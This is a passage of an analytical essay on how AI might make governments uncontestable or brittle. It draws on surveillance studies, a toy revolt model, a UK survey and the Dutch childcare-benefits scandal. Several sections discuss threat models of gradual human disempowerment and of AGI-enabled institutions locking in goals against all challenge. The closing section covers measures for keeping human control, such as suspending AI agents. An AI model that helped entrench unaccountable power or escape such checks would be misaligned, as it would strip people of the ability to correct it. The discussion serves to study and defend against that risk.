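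Yang's experiment concerns censorship, where people have a reason to hide what the model is meant to detect. A model that finds overpayments by comparing bank records with benefit claims wouldn't have the same problem. An autocrat might therefore run an accurate benefit office without knowing that claimants hate him.

Even a model with good data needs a threshold. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that a ruler who uses AI to find opponents faces much the same choice as an office looking for fraud. If the threshold is low, the police harass many harmless people, whose anger creates new opponents, but if it is high, they miss real threats. The article describes China as swinging between tightening its controls and abruptly loosening them, a pattern it calls "threshold whiplash".

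There are good replies to this argument. Cameras and sensors can show the capital a riot that a local official seeking promotion would have played down. A reader commenting on Farrell's essay also objects that the Chinese party has governed since 1949 with little reliable data on public opinion. The reader draws on Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), which argues that such regimes last because the revolutions and civil wars that created them produced a loyal elite and an army closely tied to the party. A ruler with such backing can stay in power for a long time despite being badly wrong about public opinion.

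### States that need fewer people

The argument that uncontestable rule could last starts from why governments have had to please people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served human interests partly because they depended on human cooperation. Governments needed workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to run things, and most laws work only because most people obey them voluntarily. Building on the work of the historian Charles Tilly, the paper argues that this dependence pushed governments to educate people and give them political rights. Even a totalitarian state needed people to staff its security forces, and those people could refuse to shoot.

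AI could weaken each of these ties. If machines produce most of a country's output, the government can live on taxes from AI companies and has less reason to invest in its citizens. If automated systems do the policing, the government no longer has to worry that the police will sympathise with a crowd. Surveillance may also let the government break up protests before they grow large enough to matter. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that anyone plans this. Governments would adopt the systems because they are cheaper, easier to control or useful against rival states. Elections might continue while having less and less effect on what the state does.

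Some governments already depend less on their citizens. A "rentier state" gets most of its income from something like oil exports, so it can tax people lightly and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues treat such states as an early example of the danger. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Income from AI might therefore do more to preserve a government that is already unaccountable than to destroy a democracy with strong institutions. The comparison is imperfect because AI could replace police officers, while a government funded by oil still has to employ them.

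Public payments could increase the government's leverage further. If people lose their wages to automation and the state supports them instead, they depend on the state more than it depends on them. A benefit office that supports most of the population would be very powerful, however generous it was, because anyone thinking of joining a protest would have to consider the risk of losing their payments.

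In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if no rival was strong enough to defeat it. Institutions have always drifted from their founders' aims, because founders die, successors read the same words differently, and rivals or rebels take over. AGI systems don't age, and an institution that used them could store a detailed description of its goals in many places, restore any copy that became corrupted, and ask the original version of a system how to interpret an unclear instruction.

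The claim is only that this would be technically feasible. Somebody would first have to build AGI, make it pursue the chosen goals reliably and gain enough power to protect the institution from everyone else. The argument does show that an institution can be competent without being open to challenge. For example, a locked-in benefit office might correct every misread payslip within seconds but never reconsider whether it should rank savings above accuracy.

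### One model with both results

A small model based on Przeworski's argument makes the disagreement between these two camps easier to see. Suppose poor citizens form a movement that wants the government to put accurate payments above savings. The movement has just lost and must choose between accepting defeat and revolting. "Revolting" here means any attempt to win outside the rules, such as backing a coup or bringing the capital to a halt.

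The movement values having its goal in force at 10 a year. It cares less about the future than the present, so it counts each year's benefit at 0.9 times the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.9). Having the goal in force every year from next year onwards is therefore worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + ... = 90.

If the movement accepts defeat, the government will adopt the movement's goal each year with probability *p*, so accepting is worth 90*p*. If it revolts, it wins for good with probability *q* but suffers harm *c* from arrests, injuries and lost income, so revolt is worth 90*q* − *c*. The movement stays peaceful as long as 90*p* is at least 90*q* − *c*.

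If winning is worth 90 and a revolt has a 30% chance of success (*q* = 0.3) and a cost of 15, revolt is worth 27 − 15 = 12. The movement therefore accepts defeat if *p*, its chance of winning if it obeys, is at least 12/90, or about 0.13. It can expect to lose most of the time and still prefer to obey. If nobody can contest the goal, *p* is zero and accepting defeat is worth nothing. Peace then requires either a cost of at least 27 or a chance of successful revolt no higher than about 0.17.

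| Situation | *p* | *q* | *c* | Value of accepting | Value of revolt | What the movement does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can contest the goal | 0.2 | 0.3 | 15 | 18 | 12 | Accepts |
| Nobody can contest it | 0 | 0.3 | 15 | 0 | 12 | Revolts |
| Nobody can contest it, and revolt costs more | 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 0 | −3 | Accepts |
| Nobody can contest it, and revolt rarely succeeds | 0 | 0.1 | 15 | 0 | −6 | Accepts |

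Automated policing could produce either of the last two situations. Cameras that identify everyone in a crowd make joining it riskier, and software that finds the organisers early makes them less likely to succeed. Someone watching only the streets would see the same calm in three of the four rows.

The difference appears in a crisis. Suppose the army splits and the chance that a revolt succeeds jumps to 0.35 everywhere. Where people can contest the goal, revolt is now worth 16.5, still less than the 18 they get from accepting, so they stay at home. In the last two rows, revolt is now worth 1.5 and 16.5, while accepting is still worth nothing, so both governments face a revolt. Wintrobe's dilemma would lead us to expect this kind of brittle peace. The ruler may not see the revolt coming, because people hid their anger while it was dangerous to show it. Yang's results suggest that automated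 censorship would also be least accurate during such a crisis.

But the brittleness depends on the cost of revolt. At a cost of 90, the movement would gain nothing by revolting even if it were certain to win, so a crisis that only improved its chances would give it no reason to revolt. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world like this. Both camps can therefore be right, but about governments with different amounts of control.

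The stakes also matter in the model. If claimants would go hungry without accurate payments, they might value the goal at 50 a year instead of 10. Having it permanently would be worth 450, and with the original cost and chance of success they would accept defeat only if *p* was at least 0.27, twice as high as before. A government that guarantees everyone a basic income whatever the result of a vote can therefore keep the peace with less frequent changes of goal.

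All these numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a great deal. It treats the movement as one person, but each member would rather stay at home while others take the risk, so real groups often stay quiet even when a revolt would benefit them. It assumes that winning a revolt secures the goal permanently, though many revolutions have disappointed the people who fought in them. It omits insiders, who removed most of the leaders in Svolik's count and may have a much better chance of success than a crowd. It also lets the movement only accept or revolt, while real people can emigrate, cheat or stop cooperating.

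### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some evidence suggests that AI has already made protest rarer. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared records of local unrest in China with government purchases of facial-recognition technology. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest in their area, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The data included 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

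A before-and-after comparison could mislead, because protests often fade without any new cameras. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not how angry they are. Weather that favoured protest increased unrest less in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in places that hadn't.

In the model's terms, the cameras raised *c* or lowered *q*. The study doesn't show whether local people got what they had been protesting for, so it can't distinguish towns where the government satisfied people from towns where it frightened them. The study also takes its incidents from a database built on news reports. If the authorities in heavily watched places were better at keeping protests out of the news, the real effect would be smaller than the measured one.

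Events after the study period also suggest that surveillance had not ended open opposition. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against strict Covid-19 controls, and some called for Xi Jinping to step down. Police used phone data and cameras to trace participants. Within weeks the government dropped most of the controls, though the rapid spread of the virus and the economic damage had also made them hard to sustain. Xi and the regime stayed in power and the policy changed, but people had to take serious risks to object to it.

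### A British survey on losing control

Evidence from democracies is mostly about attitudes. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of how a government might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. Officials did the work in some descriptions, and AI did it faster and more cheaply in others. Some of the AI descriptions added a paragraph about a problem, such as how hard it was to challenge the AI's decisions. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they felt people were losing control over important government decisions.

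The average rating was 4.14 when officials did the work and 5.36 when the description stressed that people could hardly contest the AI's decisions. Descriptions that mentioned only AI's benefits raised the rating by 0.36, so the paragraph about contestability added about 0.86. Warnings that the government had become dependent on AI, or that nobody could understand the AI's decisions, had about the same effect, with an average rating of 5.43 for each.

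Trust followed a different pattern, rising from 3.21 to 3.71 when people read only about the benefits and falling below the level for human officials when they also read about one of the problems. Wuttke and colleagues describe a risk of "failure by success", in which early gains in speed win support for AI until people notice what they have given up.

The wording probably exaggerated the effect. In the tax example, the paragraph on contestability said that officials were rubber stamps, that the AI reviewed objections first, and that getting a human review required an expensive lawsuit. It ended with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Almost anyone would dislike that office, and the experiment can't separate the effect of being unable to challenge decisions from the effects of the staff cuts or the tone. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and the participants came from an online panel,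 not a random sample of the population.

The survey's ratings don't measure instability either, since choosing 5 instead of 4 on a scale isn't the same as joining a revolt, refusing to pay tax or even changing one's vote. At most, the survey measures how people perceive *p*, their chance of changing what the government does, and not what they would risk to change it or whether they would succeed. But the results do suggest that a government that closes off challenges can't count on faster service to keep people's trust once they know it has done so.

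### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

A scandal in the Netherlands shows how a government can fall while its institutions survive. The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs, and the parents pay the rest. For years the authority reclaimed the whole benefit over small errors. A parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share might have to repay all €12,000. From 2013 the authority also chose which applications to check using a risk model that took account of whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Tens of thousands of parents fell into debt, and some lost their jobs, homes or marriages.

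For years, the usual ways to challenge the authority's decisions failed. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families and called for compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, warned in a memo that it had acted unlawfully. Her managers didn't act on the memo, and members of parliament saw it only in 2020.

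People outside the authority exposed the affair. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, collected her clients' cases. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published what they found, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents. A parliamentary inquiry found in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The inquiry criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials.

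The Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, but the regime was never in danger. The constitution, courts and electoral system continued as before. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, lost very little, because an election was due in March anyway. His party won the most seats, and a year after the resignation he formed a new government with the same three partners.

The affair is weaker evidence for the third kind of stability. The institutions corrected themselves, but it took more than a decade, and many parents were still waiting for full compensation years after the cabinet resigned. Governments can also resign without learning much. But critics could keep working inside the system. Omtzigt founded a party that won 20 of the 150 seats in parliament in 2023, though it lost them all two years later. Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents in 2024.

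Contestability alone doesn't explain why the constitution survived. The Netherlands is rich, its democracy is old, and the parents were too few and too scattered to threaten the state, so the case doesn't test whether a large group would revolt if it had no hope. But the affair counts against the idea that exposing a government's failures endangers the state.

Frequent changes of government can be dangerous. The French Fourth Republic had more than 20 governments in 12 years and collapsed in 1958, when its government was too weak to deal with a revolt by the army in Algeria. But Italy has had more than 60 governments under its postwar constitution, which is still in force. A state needs enough continuity to carry out its decisions, but a professional civil service and settled procedures can provide that without making the state's goals impossible to challenge.

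### Keeping a way back

If calm in a highly automated state no longer shows whether people accept its goals, the practical task is to preserve ways of changing course. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence. They suggest measuring this loss, for example by tracking how many important decisions AI systems make, and limiting how much influence those systems gain.

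In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish handing authority to AI from permanent disempowerment, which happens only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. People may still have a way to regain it as long as they keep effective rights to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

For the benefit office, a legislature could put these conditions into the act. It could keep the power to suspend the agents by a simple vote, require the office to keep its records in a form another supplier's system can read, and forbid it to stop anyone's payment because of a protest. The office would also need a few dozen caseworkers who still know how to decide a claim. They couldn't run the office on their own, but they could keep the most urgent payments going while the legislature switched off agents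 pursuing a goal it had rejected.
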